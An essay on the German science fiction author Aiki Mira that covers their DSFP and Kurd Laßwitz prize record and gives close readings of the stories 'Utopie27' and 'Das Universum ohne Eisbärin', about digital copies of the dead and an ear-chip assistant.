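# Aiki Mira's prize-winning short stories about artificial minds and digital existence

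## The author, the two prizes and the stories they honoured

Aiki Mira is a German science fiction author from Hamburg. Mira's short stories deal with digital copies of the dead (programs that reproduce a particular person's mind or manner), artificial minds, and what people owe to beings that are not human. "Utopie27" won both leading German science fiction prizes in 2022, and "Die Grenze der Welt" won one of them in 2023.

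Mira studied media communication in London and Bremen and then researched youth culture and computer games, according to the short biography in UKLitag's *Aiki Mira*. Mira's first published story came out in February 2021 in *c't*, a computer magazine that also prints fiction. Novels followed from 2022, and in 2023 Mira received the Chrysalis Award of the European Science Fiction Society and began to co-host *Das war morgen*, a podcast of the broadcaster SWR, with the political scientist Isabella Hermann. Mira's *My Croatian Grandmother spoke to me in French* (2026) is the keynote they gave in Berlin on 3 July 2026 at EuroCon, the European science fiction convention. Gebauer, who uses science fiction in workshops about the future, wrote in a portrait for the magazine *Oya* that Mira's voice had been heard for only a few years but had quickly become important. Mira is non-binary and uses they/them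 or no pronouns in English. *Aiki Mira*, the author page of the French publisher Asiathèque, introduces Mira as non-binary in its English text but then uses "her" in one sentence and "his" in another.

### How the two prizes work

The Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis (DSFP) is the award of the Science Fiction Club Deutschland, which dates from 1955 and is the oldest and largest general science fiction club in the German-speaking countries. The club first gave the prize in 1985. Its members chose the winners by poll for two years, and a committee of volunteers has chosen them since. The organisers write in *The German Science Fiction Award* that the committee's members "try to read all published German-language science fiction". A work qualifies if its author wrote it in German and it first appeared professionally in the previous year. The prize has two categories, best story and best novel.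 Each winner gets a medal and 1,000 euros, which come from a club member, Thomas Recktenwald, and from the foundation behind Villa Fantastica, a library of fantastic literature in Vienna. The committee also publishes a ranking of the nominated works and a laudatio explaining why the winner won.

The Kurd Laßwitz Preis (KLP), named after an early German science fiction writer, carries no money and has up to ten categories. Most are decided by people who work in the field in Germany, Austria and Switzerland as authors, translators, editors, publishers, artists or specialist journalists. They send in nominations, a pre-selection committee helps turn the most frequent ones into a ballot, and the voters then distribute points. Only the translation and radio play categories go to expert juries.

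According to the organisers' results sheet for Kurd Laßwitz Preis (2026), 116 of the 290 people eligible to vote did so, the second-highest turnout in the prize's history. Voters had submitted 111 nominations for best story, covering 44 texts, of which thirteen reached the ballot. Ninety-two people voted in the category. They could also give points to "no prize" if they thought none of the nominees worthy, and that option received ten points.

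The KLP names one winner in each category and awards no second or third prizes, so lower places only show the order of points. Mira's latest result was fifth place in 2026 for "Ausreißende Sterne", with 86 points. The winner, Yvonne Tunnat's "Nano Godt", had 111, less than an eighth of all the points in the category. Third place had 91 points and sixth had 83, so a handful of voters could have moved Mira's story up or down by a rank or two. The exact rank is therefore less informative than the fact that the story was one of thirteen to reach the ballot and drew respectable support there.

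### The record

The table covers the DSFP rankings of 2022 and 2023 and the KLP ballots of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026. "Finalist" means a place on the KLP's final ballot.

| Story | Place and year of publication | Prize and result |
|---|---|---|
| "Utopie27" (Utopia 27) | *Am Anfang war das Bild*, anthology, Hirnkost, 2021 | DSFP 2022: winner. KLP 2022: winner |
| "Das Universum ohne Eisbärin" (The universe without a female polar bear) | *c't* 5/2021 | DSFP 2022: 2nd. KLP 2022: finalist |
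| "Vorsicht Synthetisches Leben!" (Careful, synthetic life!) | *Exodus* 43, 2021 | DSFP 2022: 5th. KLP 2022: finalist |
| "Die Grenze der Welt" (The limit of the world) | *Exodus* 44, 2022 | DSFP 2023: winner. KLP 2023: finalist |
| "Digital Detox" | *Future Fiction Magazine* 02/22, 2022 | KLP 2023: finalist |
| "Die Zukunft" (The future) | *Der Tod kommt auf Zahnrädern*, anthology, Amrûn, 2022 | KLP 2023: finalist |
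| "Nicht von dieser Welt" (Not of this world) | *Nova* 32, 2023 | KLP 2024: finalist |
| "Ausreißende Sterne" (Runaway stars) | *Andymonaden*, anthology, Memoranda, 2025 | KLP 2026: 5th, 86 points (winner: 111) |

Mira began publishing fiction in 2021, and in 2022 three stories from that first year made both lists, which no author had managed before. The DSFP committee ranked eight stories, and Mira's came first, second and fifth. *Andromeda Nachrichten 278*, an issue of Science Fiction Club Deutschland's magazine, gives the full ranking. Three of the ten stories on the KLP ballot were also Mira's, and File 770's *Kurd Laßwitz Preis 2022 Finalists* (2022) reproduces the ballot with English titles. The American trade magazine Locus reported the DSFP win in *2022 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners* (2022).

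"Utopie27" appeared in *Am Anfang war das Bild* ("In the beginning there was the image"), an anthology Mira edited with Uli Bendick and Mario Franke. Two more of its stories, by Janika Rehak and Marco Rauch, came third and seventh for the DSFP, and the KLP voters put the three editors second for the special prize for a single outstanding achievement.

A year later the two prizes went to different stories. File 770's *Kurd Laßwitz Award 2023 Finalists* (2023) again lists three stories by Mira among ten: "Digital Detox", "Die Grenze der Welt" and "Die Zukunft". None of them won the KLP for best story, which went to Uwe Hermann's "Die Nachrichtenmacher", as Locus' *2023 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2023) reported. The DSFP committee gave its prize to "Die Grenze der Welt", and Locus' *2023 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners* (2023) does not list Hermann's story among the seven that the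 committee ranked. Both stories had appeared in the same issue of the magazine *Exodus* (no. 44), so the committee can hardly have overlooked Hermann's. The two bodies preferred different stories from much the same field, since six of the seven stories in the DSFP ranking had also been on the KLP ballot.

Mira's three titles on the 2023 KLP ballot may have split the vote among Mira's supporters, but KLP voters award points and can back more than one story, and Mira won in 2022 with three titles on the ballot.

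Locus' *2024 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Shortlist* (2024) includes Mira's "Nicht von dieser Welt", a story from the magazine *Nova*. "Ausreißende Sterne", from Michael Wehren's anthology *Andymonaden*, followed on the 2026 KLP ballot. Patricia Eckermann's "Sabotage", from the same anthology, also placed in the upper half of that ballot, three points behind Mira's story.

Mira's novels have a separate prize record, which is easily confused with that of the stories. *Neongrau* won the KLP for best novel in 2023, and *Neurobiest* won it in 2024. The DSFP committee placed *Neongrau* only fifth in 2023, with another novel by Mira, *Titans Kinder*, fourth. In 2026 *Denial of Service* came third in the KLP's novel category with 126 points, against 204 for Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham*. *Proxi. An Apocalyptic Utopia*, an S. Fischer sheet offering a 2024 novel to foreign publishers, carries the words "Awarded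 the Kurd Laßwitz Prize and the German Science Fiction Prize" directly under the title, so a reader would naturally assume that the novel won both. The words refer to Mira's earlier work, and the German Science Fiction Prize they mention is the DSFP that Mira won for short stories.

### What a win is evidence of

A KLP win means that a good number of people who earn at least part of their living writing, editing, translating or publishing science fiction thought a story the best of its year, but these voters don't give reasons. The DSFP committee does explain its choice, and it praises "Utopie27", in which a mourner visits the digital copy of a dead brother, on literary grounds. Yvonne Tunnat and Franz Hardt, who wrote the laudatio, call the story many-layered, moving and excellent in style. They admire its images, the details given to minor characters, and the balance between a familiar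 near future and technology that clearly does not exist yet. They also find the main character's slow withdrawal from the world convincing. Much of the laudatio is about grief and the distress of young people.

Tunnat and Hardt wonder whether the narrator might be a simulated mind, but they raise this as a puzzle about the ending and leave it open. Neither claims that a program like the one in the story could be built, that it would be conscious, or that anyone would owe it anything.

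That year the committee gave its novel prize to Sven Haupt's *Stille zwischen den Sternen*, in which an artificial intelligence named Jane loves the human pilot of a spaceship. Christine Witt's laudatio lists the questions the book raises, including whether an artificial intelligence can be human and whether it can love, and praises Haupt for handling them lightly and without pathos. Here too, the committee was rewarding the treatment of a question, so a member who thought the answer was plainly no could still have voted for the book. Mira's prizes are likewise good evidence that informed readers found the stories well made, but not that those readers share any view about machine minds the stories might express.

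The small size of the scene is a further reason for caution. Tunnat, who co-wrote the laudatio for "Utopie27" in 2022, came second to Mira for the DSFP in 2023 with the story "Morsche Haut" and beat Mira to the KLP in 2026. Tunnat and Janika Rehak also edited *Der Tod kommt auf Zahnrädern*, the anthology that includes Mira's "Die Zukunft". Sylvana Freyberg, chief editor of the club magazine that printed the laudatio, was one of the two editors of *Future Fiction Magazine* when it ran "Digital Detox". None of this suggests that anyone bent the rules. In a field where a few dozen stories a year are considered and fewer than a hundred people vote on them, authors, editors and judges are bound to know one another. But the two prizes are therefore not fully independent, and a double win such as that of "Utopie27" counts for somewhat less than it would if the people involved were strangers. The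 disagreement of 2023, however, suggests that the committee and the professionals do not merely follow each other.

### Translations

Little of this work is available to readers who don't know German. In its sheet for *Proxi*, S. Fischer announced an English translation of a story called "A Step into Emptiness". It probably appeared in *Amplitudes: Stories of Queer and Trans Futurity*, a 2025 English-language anthology that Goodreads' *Aiki Mira* page lists among Mira's publications. The first of Mira's texts to come out in French has a title that Asiathèque translates into English as "A fluctuation in the void". Neither title matches any of the eight in the table.

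English readers therefore depend largely on summaries and translated titles for the prize-winning stories. Cora Buhlert translated the titles of the three stories from 2021 when translating the KLP's 2022 ballot for File 770. Mira's novel *Proxi* may appear in English before the stories do, since S. Fischer's *Proxi. A Utopia of the End Times* lists the world English rights as sold to Rosarium Publishing.

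## A dead brother's digital copy in "Utopie27"

"Utopie27" appeared in the anthology *Am Anfang war das Bild*, for which Bendick, Mira and Franke asked authors to write stories inspired by pictures that artists had created for the purpose. Each story then inspired another picture, so two pictures frame each of the eighteen stories. Mira's narrator, Lu, is a young person who lost both parents early and has now lost a brother, Kajin. Lu visits a digital copy of Kajin every day until the copy leaves.

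### The plot

Yvonne Tunnat and Franz Hardt retell the story and quote Lu in their laudatio, which Science Fiction Club Deutschland printed in its magazine. They call Lu "she", but the sentences they quote are all in the first person and don't indicate a gender. Lu remarks early on that Kajin spends more time with Lu now that he is dead than he ever did before. Lu used to think that the dead disappear, but has found that "they only grow deeper into us".

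Lu's job also involves death. They design virtual memorial pages and organise virtual funerals, and they struggle with the work. In the end, Lu says, only photos and videos remain, and these "burn themselves in as if they were real memories". Demand is high because young people in this world no longer live to old age. Lu compares them to seedlings that break in the first storm or dry out in the first drought.

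Lu stopped going out after Kajin died, and leftover food is rotting in the flat. Every day Lu goes to Utopie26, a digital hereafter, and meets the copy of Kajin there. Kajin had been a successful gamer. The two were very close, and he used to call Lu a "crumpled little bird".

Lu becomes more and more absorbed in virtual reality and feels at ease there in flight, "in the heart of the crowd", between the fleeting and the infinite. Mira's wording closely follows Charles Baudelaire's description of the flâneur, the idle stroller of the modern city, in *The Painter of Modern Life* (1863). Lu feels at home in the crowd, as the flâneur does among strangers in the street, but without leaving the flat.

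Then the copy tells Lu that all the digital inhabitants of Utopie26, itself included, have joined together and will move on. Lu can no longer reach Utopie26 or Kajin. Neighbours still bring Lu food and repair the bathroom. Tunnat and Hardt take this as a sign that bonds between people have survived in an otherwise broken world, but add that it does Lu no good. The story breaks off with the words "Then I close my eyes and fly –".

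### A story about grief

Tunnat and Hardt read the story mainly as one about grief. They single out one sentence, in which darkness washes up against Lu from all sides at once, as the core of the story and a hint at its ending. Their list of themes at the end of the laudatio includes grief, death and the search for oneself, a purpose and a home, but not artificial minds. They also think the story gives insight into the tormented souls of many young people, and mention that the young in Lu's world feel like the only ones left after everyone else has died.

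They admire the style, quoting a sentence about the sound of a tuba somewhere in the building, perhaps a neighbour's, coming through the walls "like a scent". They also like the newly coined words and the way Mira shows the darker side of this future without stopping to explain it.

The plot supports the emphasis on grief. A mourner who sees the dead person every day has not had to accept the loss, and when the copy leaves, Lu has to face it all at once, with little strength left. Readers can follow this without deciding whether the copy has feelings. But grief is probably not the whole subject, because Mira named the story after Utopie27, and the place Lu visits is Utopie26.

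Utopie27 is the newer version of the digital hereafter, and the two names look like successive software releases. The difference, according to a passage Tunnat and Hardt quote from the story, is that "the digitised consciousness" in Utopie27 does not know that it exists in a simulated environment. They don't say which character explains this, or whether Lu has ever knowingly used the new version.

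### Three readings of the ending

Lu can no longer tell what is real from what is imagined, and Tunnat and Hardt write that the reader can't either. They raise three possibilities as questions and don't choose between them.

Lu may already be dead, and may be a simulated mind in Utopie27 without knowing it. The title fits this reading best, as does Lu's remark about spending more time with Kajin than ever, which is less strange if both of them are dead. It is hard to see why anyone would build an afterlife that includes a flat with rotting food and a broken bathroom, although the software might have continued the life Lu was leading before. This reading also matters most for how we think of the copies. If Lu is one of them, the reader has been inside a copy's mind from the first page, and that mind grieves, remembers and enjoys the sound of a tuba. At least some digital minds in the story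 would then be conscious.

Or Lu may have come to believe that they are in Utopie27, and may intend to leave a simulation rather than to die. The last word of the story is "flying", Lu's word for moving about in virtual reality, which supports this reading. Lu has also just seen the inhabitants of Utopie26 leave, and may want to follow them. If Lu's belief is true, a digitised mind has seen through the deception that Utopie27 depends on, and may be able to leave as the others did. If it is false, Lu is a living person who dies because of a mistake, and we learn nothing about whether the copies are conscious.

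The third possibility is that Lu is in the physical world and is about to die unintentionally, as Kajin may have done. The neighbours, the food, the bathroom and Lu's long decline support this reading, since they fit the life of someone who has a body and is neglecting it. In this case, Lu's story would be the same whether the copies were conscious or mere imitations.

Tunnat and Hardt seem to lean towards a death. Before listing the possibilities, they say flatly that the story does not end well for Lu, which would be a strange thing to say of a successful escape. Gebauer reports in *Utopischer Impuls als Widerstand* (2026) that Mira finds it very important that things end well for characters. This is only weak evidence for an escape, because the conversation took place about five years after the story appeared and does not deal with it.

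If Utopie27 works as described, a mind inside it has the same kind of experiences as a living person, so nothing Lu sees or feels can show whether Lu is alive or inside Utopie27. The title is a different kind of clue because it comes from Mira, not from Lu's experience. It makes the first reading more likely, but Mira could also have chosen it because Lu's belief about Utopie27 is what matters at the end.

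### Is the copy Kajin?

Lu calls the copy "my brother" and "he", while Tunnat and Hardt are less consistent. They call it Kajin's digital self and Kajin's digital copy, but when Utopie26 becomes unreachable, they write that Lu's brother has become unreachable. They also explain that Kajin means "Where is the life?", which suits a character whose status is uncertain.

The first question is whether the copy is anybody at all. The second is whether, if it is somebody, it is Kajin.

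The copy's departure is the best evidence in the plot that it is more than a service for Lu, because a likeness made to comfort the bereaved would have no reason to leave. But the departure doesn't show that the copy is Kajin. A new being with Kajin's memories and manner that had never grown up with Lu might leave just as easily, or more easily.

Whether the copy could be Kajin depends partly on what a person is. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival matters because a person's memories, intentions and character continue, not because of strict identity, and that a replica could continue them after the original body is gone. On this view, if the copy is good enough, Kajin has kept most of what he would have had by staying alive. Philosophers who think that a person is a living human organism would say that Kajin died with his body and that the copy is at most someone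 new who remembers his life.

It depends just as much on how the copy was made. A program that imitates Kajin from recordings has a weaker claim than one that reproduces the workings of his brain, and a successful gamer could easily have left enough recordings for a good imitation. Tunnat and Hardt don't mention how the copy was made. The phrase "the digitised consciousness" suggests a transferred mind, but it describes the newer system. A company selling an afterlife would also have good reason to use such a phrase whether or not it was true.

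Lu knew Kajin better than anyone, but may not be a reliable judge of how closely the copy resembles him. Lu says that photos and videos burn themselves in as if they were real memories, and after so many visits, some of what Lu remembers of Kajin may come from the copy. If so, it is not surprising that the copy resembles the Kajin Lu remembers.

### The copies decide to leave

The inhabitants of Utopie26 make their own collective decision to leave, and Lu hears of it only afterwards. As far as the plot summary in the laudatio goes, they don't say why they are leaving or where they are going, and no living person has any say in the matter. People may have created this hereafter so that the bereaved could visit their dead, but the dead have plans of their own that have nothing to do with visitors.

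Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) ends in a similar way, when the operating systems that people have fallen in love with all leave together. Those systems had no earlier life for anyone to mourn, whereas Lu is losing Kajin for the second time, and this time Kajin has decided to go.

If the copies are conscious, they probably have moral standing, and it would be hard to justify keeping them in Utopie26 for the sake of the people who miss them. Most people would think it wrong to lock up a living brother because his sibling couldn't cope without him. But they would also expect a brother who saw Lu every day, and knew the state Lu was in, to do something about it before he moved away. So being more like Kajin gives the copy a stronger right to leave, but also seems to give it a greater obligation to Lu.

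In the conversation with Gebauer, Mira asks when a relationship with a robot or chatbot helps a person and when it becomes harmful. Lu's visits to Utopie26 seem to both help and harm, because they give Lu company but take up time Lu might have spent getting to know the neighbours.

The phrase "joined together" is also ambiguous. The German verb, *sich zusammenschließen*, normally means to band together, as workers do in a union, in which case Kajin leaves as one member of a group. For digital minds it could also mean to merge, and then there might be no separate Kajin for Lu to find. Mira's novel *Titans Kinder* (2022) uses a related idea. In a scene Gebauer quotes, a delegate introduces herself as one of "Jona" and then introduces her two companions in the same way. The three are a "polyperson", several persons who share one identity, and the law on Earth now recognises such beings. Nothing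 in the laudatio indicates that the copies in "Utopie27" have become something similar, but the novel makes the possibility less far-fetched than it would be with another author.

The same events could also be explained by a company shutting down the copies because a new version was ready, as often happens with software. The company might have had them say goodbye first as a courtesy. "We are moving on" would then be a script, and the supposedly joint decision would have been the company's. Tunnat and Hardt don't consider this and take the announcement at face value. So does Lu, the only witness, who has lost touch with reality by then.

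### Minds that do not know where they are

The designers of Utopie27 can wrong its inhabitants only if the inhabitants are conscious. The story's phrase suggests that they are, and on the first reading of the ending, Lu proves it. If they are conscious, the designers wrong them by withholding the most important fact about their situation.

One objection to this is that the inhabitants of Utopie27 can't decide to leave, because they don't know they are living in a simulation. The inhabitants of Utopie26 presumably did know, since ignorance is what distinguishes the new version from the old, and this knowledge allowed them to talk about it and leave. The new version would therefore prevent a second departure, whether or not anyone designed it for this purpose.

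Robert Nozick gave a more general objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while making them believe that everything was really happening. He thought most of us would refuse to enter, since we want to do things and not only experience doing them. If he is right, a mind in Utopie27 is missing something even if every day there is pleasant. But people would enter Nozick's machine by choice. If the dead of Utopie27 agreed beforehand, their complaint is weaker, although they could never change their minds, because they no longer remember agreeing. Tunnat and Hardt don't mention whether anyone asked the dead for their consent.

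Keeping the dead unaware that they have died may be kind in a happy simulation, because it spares them a shock and lets them go on living. This is a poor defence of Utopie27 in Lu's case. If Lu is in the simulation, they are living alone in squalor and mourning Kajin for a condition they share, so ignorance has spared them very little and the truth might have been a comfort.

Utopie27 could also harm people who are not in it. Once such a system exists, living people can't rule out that they are inside it, since their lives would feel the same if they were. Most people would dismiss this doubt, though someone as isolated and unhappy as Lu might not. The neighbours can bring food and mend the bathroom, but they can't prove to Lu that any of it is real. On the second reading, if Lu's belief is false, the doubt contributes to the death of a person nobody has digitised.

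## "Die Grenze der Welt" and the shortlisted stories

In Mira's first published story, "Das Universum ohne Eisbärin" (2021), an artificial being called Tego appears in almost every scene. Tego is a talking neurochip that people wear in the inner ear. Freyberg, Ritter and Stricker (2024) printed Mira's own English translation, "The Universe without the Polar Bear", in *Rotting Skin and other quirks of German Science Fiction 2024*, a free magazine for visitors to two conventions abroad, so people who don't read German can read at least this shortlisted story in full. The same issue has the opening of "Utopie27" in English. In it, people call Lu "Kajin's little sister", and her birthday cake has twenty-seven lights, so the number in the title may be her age as well as a software version.

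### The plot of "Das Universum ohne Eisbärin"

An old woman tells the story in the first person. She and her partner, both unnamed, are starting a ten-hour flight home. On long flights people can take Tego out without setting off a warning signal. The two women are too old to have it permanently implanted, but their grown-up daughter has an implant. Young people like her only rest at night, because the implant keeps their bodies on constant alert. The partner takes hers out and falls asleep. The narrator keeps hers in, because being without Tego feels to her like flying without a seat belt.

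Then breaking news of several explosions with no survivors comes through the chip. The daughter, a climate activist, was on her way to a rig, and the narrator understands at once that she is dead. It is less clear whether the daughter was a victim or a bomber. This world has small bombs that people can swallow, and the narrator later searches her call records for any sign that her daughter knew about them. She finds none, but isn't certain. The airport staff seem to pity the couple, which makes it a little more likely that the daughter was a victim, though they might also pity the parents of a bomber.

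The narrator decides that her partner must not find out. She takes out her own Tego so that it can't record what she is about to do, stamps on her partner's, and tells the crew it was an accident. Tego is also an identity document, so the authorities hold the two women in a windowless room before letting them go. At home the narrator illegally registers a new Tego in her partner's name. She uses it to hire a company called EX-IT, which deletes a person from someone else's data. The law allows this only in exceptional circumstances, and she chooses "Violent death" from the list that Tego reads out.

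She then puts an anaesthetic in her partner's juice. The partner has three initials tattooed on her palm, one for each member of the family. While she is unconscious, the narrator cuts out one of the initials with a piece of broken glass.

Afterwards she draws her sleeping partner with a pencil, leaves out the wrinkles, and sees her daughter's face. A second form, which would delete the daughter from the narrator's own data, is still in her outbox. Tego reminds her of it, notices that she is crying, and plays a five-second recording the daughter made as a child. The narrator waits a little longer before sending the form. The story ends as she prepares to jump into another universe that is "still whole, but empty".

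### How people live with Tego

Tego serves as a phone, identity card, newsreader and personal assistant, and it stores much of what its wearer remembers. It has no body apart from the chip. The narrator's removable model records sound, while the newest implants can also take photographs and record video.

It is unclear how many Tegos there are. The narrator speaks of "my Tego" and "her Tego", as people do of their phones, but when she remembers her daughter's childhood there is only "Tego", as if the family had shared a single companion. Her partner's replacement Tego arrives within hours and seems to need only a new security key and the partner's favourite services: weather, world news, political travelogues and yoga. Whether the narrator has killed someone or only broken an earpiece depends on whether each chip is a separate someone or one of many outlets for a single service. Neither she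 nor anyone else in the story considers that she may have killed someone. She knows the act is punishable, but the officials who investigate it are concerned with border security.

In Mira's own English translation, the narrator nearly always calls Tego "he", but she calls her partner's Tego "it" when she drops it on the floor and steps on it. The "he" may be left over from German, where the word for a chip is masculine. Mira could have changed it when translating, though, and "he" suits the way the narrator talks about a device that has been in her ear for decades.

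In the year the daughter was born, governments responded to the new bombs with more surveillance, and Tego began to serve as an identity card. Crowds all over the world marched against it. By the time of the flight, the protests are over, people accept Tego calmly, and no one can even log on to public transport without one.

The narrator trusts Tego with her shopping and her grief, but hides her worst acts from it. She takes it out before crushing the other chip, again before preparing the anaesthetic, and again before cutting the tattoo. She fears the record it would keep, but doesn't seem to expect Tego to disapprove.

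### What Tego does without orders

Several of Tego's actions appear to be its own idea. While it reads to the narrator on the plane, its voice drops whenever she opens her eyes to watch her partner sleep, "as if he is looking at her, too". When she leans closer, it stops talking. Outside the airport, the two women don't know how to get home, and Tego suggests they rent a car privately and register the partner as an anonymous guest.

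Tego's most ambitious work is a song for the daughter's seventh birthday. It combines recordings from the day she was born, including her first cry in a hospital bed under video surveillance, the chants of crowds who were marching against Tego and wanted to get rid of it, and the death cry of the last polar bear, which died in front of zoo cameras. Tego had access to the recordings through a new fundamental right to information. Nobody had noticed at the time that the species had died out, so the family learned of it, or at least heard it, because Tego had gone through the recordings.

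This could be the work of an artist with a dark way of marking occasions, or it could be a standard feature. Phones already assemble slideshows for anniversaries, and a program that searches for loud or much-discussed events on a given date could select the same three sounds without understanding them. The narrator mentions that her daughter grew up with "such birthday songs", which makes a yearly feature more likely.

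Tego's tact also has limits that the wearer can't change. When the breaking news starts, the narrator looks at her partner again, but this time Tego doesn't go quiet. She says the words have been designed to work like explosives, and that Tego continues its bombardment "without mercy". Someone else has evidently decided that such news overrides her wishes.

The default settings also serve outsiders. Unless someone intervenes, a dead person's photos, videos, messages and conversations become a "data monument", which relatives can't open until thirty years after the death. The narrator objects that the relatives will be dead by then, before she realises that the monument is a gift to market research. This digital afterlife is more limited than the one in "Utopie27", because nobody can visit the daughter or talk to her, and nothing suggests that the data could think.

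### Whether Tego feels anything

Readers know Tego only through the narrator's account. She says it recognises gestures and the emotions behind them, and knows what will cheer her up. Tego itself quotes terms and conditions, explains factory settings and reads the news, but expresses no wish, fear or opinion.

"Wagner's Voice" by Carsten Schmitt, which won the DSFP in 2021 and which Freyberg and colleagues printed directly after Mira's contributions, is a useful comparison. Jens Wagner is losing his memory, and doctors have given him an implant that speaks to him in his own voice. It uses a model of his personality, which they built from his photos, search history and personal records, and promises to sustain that personality for as long as possible. The Voice calls itself "I", apologises when it fails to prevent an outburst, and says that it learns from its mistakes. Tego never says "I"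 in Mira's story, but this doesn't prove that only the Voice has a mind, since an apology is easy to program and a mind might have no use for the word. But Schmitt makes the reader wonder how much of Wagner is now the Voice, whereas Mira's narrator, who takes Tego out and puts it back like a pair of glasses, has no doubt where she ends and Tego begins.

The last scene is the best evidence that Tego has an inner life. The narrator is crying over the portrait, one command away from deleting her daughter, when Tego chooses, from all the recordings it could play, one that the daughter made. Tego has the facts it needs to understand the situation, because it delivered the news and helped the narrator fill in the form. A friend who knew all this might choose the same recording, to comfort her or to make her reconsider.

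However, a much simpler program that detects tears and plays a favourite would also pick this file if the narrator has smiled at it before. It would not need to register that the file's maker had died that day. The timing suggests this simpler explanation, because seconds earlier Tego sounded a warning signal to remind her about the unsent form, as it might for an unpaid bill. A friend who wanted her to reconsider would not have mentioned the form. The reminder also counts against the more cynical explanation that Tego plays the song to stop her from deleting data that is worth money to market researchers.

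Tego could do everything it does in the story with or without feelings, and the narrator doesn't ask whether it has them. She has lived with Tego for at least as long as her daughter was alive, and at the end she cares that it played the right five seconds.

### Deleting a daughter from a mother's memory

The narrator's treatment of her partner is the story's central moral problem, and how we judge it depends on how much of a person's memory is in the chip. Both women look forward to the flight as ten hours without long-term memory. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know and relies on his notes as other people rely on memory. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Tego is also part of its wearer's mind, and hiring EX-IT is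 closer to operating on the partner's brain than to clearing out her photo albums.

But the chip can't hold everything. After her Tego is destroyed, the partner still asks for news of her daughter, and in the holding room she wants to call her. The narrator realises that the tattoo works as a memory aid, so she cuts it out. This seems unlikely to be enough, since the partner carried the daughter in her thoughts for years and will wake up with a bandaged hand and a gap where the letter used to be. The narrator may have destroyed the records of the daughter's life without sparing her partner the grief.

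Even if the plan works, it is hard to defend. The partner agrees to drink some juice and have a proper sleep, and never learns what she is really agreeing to. The designers of Utopie27 keep the dead from knowing that they are dead, and the narrator does something similar to a living woman who trusts her completely. Her motive is better than theirs is likely to be. She calls her partner's ignorance a separate universe that she must not infect with her own reality, and as a result she has to mourn alone. The deletion also keeps the daughter's messages from market researchers, but she could have protected the data and still told her partner the truth.

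The second form would end her loneliness but make the loss complete. If she sends it, the portrait may be the only trace of the daughter left in the house, and both women would probably mistake it for a picture of the partner when she was young. On the plane, the narrator had thought that Tego could capture her feelings if it could paint portraits. In the end she captures them herself, making the portrait with cramped fingers on paper, where no service can delete it.

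### The bear

The polar bear is the other non-human in the story, and the only one whose capacity to suffer is beyond reasonable doubt. The German title specifies that the bear is female. The English title doesn't, but the English text calls her a sow. She never appears alive. People kept her in a zoo and filmed her, but nobody noticed when she died because everyone was looking at the protests or at a new baby.

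The last polar bear survives only as a sound, which is passed on several times. Tego put it into a birthday song. The seven-year-old daughter took it out, amplified it, doubled it, and saved it as "The last polar bear lives forever". The file name is a child's consolation, since a recording of a dying animal doesn't keep the animal alive. By the last page, the universe without the polar bear is also a universe without the daughter, and the recording doesn't keep her alive either. Her five seconds of editing are the most vivid thing she has left behind. If the narrator presses send, her own family will notice her absence as little as the world noticed the bear's.

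Mira gives the bear's death much more weight than the destruction of a Tego, so a reader who starts the story wondering what we owe to machines might finish it thinking about the bear.

### The other four stories

"Vorsicht Synthetisches Leben!" appeared in the same issue of *Exodus* as another DSFP nominee, Thomas Grüter's "Meine künstlichen Kinder" ("My artificial children"), according to SFCD's *Andromeda Nachrichten 277* (2022). The titles of "Die Grenze der Welt" and "Nicht von dieser Welt" don't show whether either story includes an artificial mind, and neither do the first story's DSFP win and the second's place on the KLP ballot.

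Titles are a poor guide to what the stories are about. One named after a polar bear, for example, is mostly about a chip in the ear. The 2023 award therefore can't simply count as a second prize for a story about machine minds.

Mira also has a short story collection, *Deshalb kann ich nicht fort* ("That is why I cannot leave"). In *Geschenktipps 2026*, a list of Christmas recommendations on the book website Literatopia, Judith calls it a great collection with some of the best short stories in German-language science fiction today.

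"Ausreißende Sterne" belongs to *Andymonaden*, an anthology of twelve stories written in response to *Andymon* (1982), a novel by Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller. According to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, *Andymon* was East Germany's most popular science fiction novel, a utopia about humanity's new beginning in space and a society of brothers and sisters.

In Steinmüller and Steinmüller's *Andymon. Eine Weltraum-Utopie. Roman*, a ship has travelled for thousands of years. In the last stage of the voyage, it produces children from fertilised egg cells and educates them as settlers. When they arrive, the planet Andymon turns out to be dead, and the children decide to turn it into a second Earth. Their parent is a machine that raised them for a task they can't carry out as planned, so the novel offers plenty of material to a writer interested in what people and machines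 owe each other.

Mira may not have taken this up, because the anthology gave its contributors a great deal of freedom. Steinmüller and Steinmüller recount in *Andymon Forever!* that the editor, the philosopher and theatre expert Michael Wehren, asked for new stories that could be sequels, prequels or set on the planet. Eleven writers accepted, and Wehren wrote the twelfth story himself. The publisher describes the results as independent tales, some of which read the novel against the grain. A contributor could therefore leave out the ship. The Steinmüllers replied with a comic story of their own, "Bei steigender Temperatur" ("At rising temperature"). For his work editing the book, voters for the Kurd Laßwitz Preis placed Wehren second in two of the special categories.

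## What Mira says about machines and other non-human persons

Mira thinks people should give up the human-centred point of view. In the conversation with Gebauer, published in *Oya*'s almanac for 2026 but probably held in mid-2025, Mira calls this necessary, citing the state of the world and the work of the American biologist and feminist theorist Donna Haraway. "We have to decentre", Mira says, and bring more-than-human perspectives into our communities.

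The remark is only partly about machines, because for Mira the more-than-human includes animals, plants and landscapes. In a February 2024 essay, Mira called this kind of writing "post-cli-fi", meaning fiction for a time when the climate is collapsing and people have to carry on regardless. AI is one of Mira's several interests. *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*, a yearbook of the genre (Wylutzki and Kettlitz, 2024), has about fifteen essays on AI, but Mira's contribution, "Unsere Zukünfte anders schreiben" ("Writing our futures differently"), is not one of them. It comes later in the volume, after a group interview about new ways of writing. In *Confluences 2025* (2025), a blog post about an online conversation with Mira that September, the interviewer lists AI alongside queerness, gaming, virtual reality and body modification, and calls Mira's vision "deeply human", which may not be quite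 what Mira was aiming for.

All the fiction Gebauer quotes comes from the novels, and Mira doesn't name any short stories in the conversation. Mira talks about "my stories" in general, but the German word, *Geschichten*, can include novels.

### How a machine becomes a character

Gebauer writes that embodied AI, landscapes, plants, animals, fungi and microbes take an active part in Mira's texts, as characters of equal dignity (*gleichwürdig*) with their own stories. The term is Gebauer's, but a writer could arrive at it from the ideas Mira draws on.

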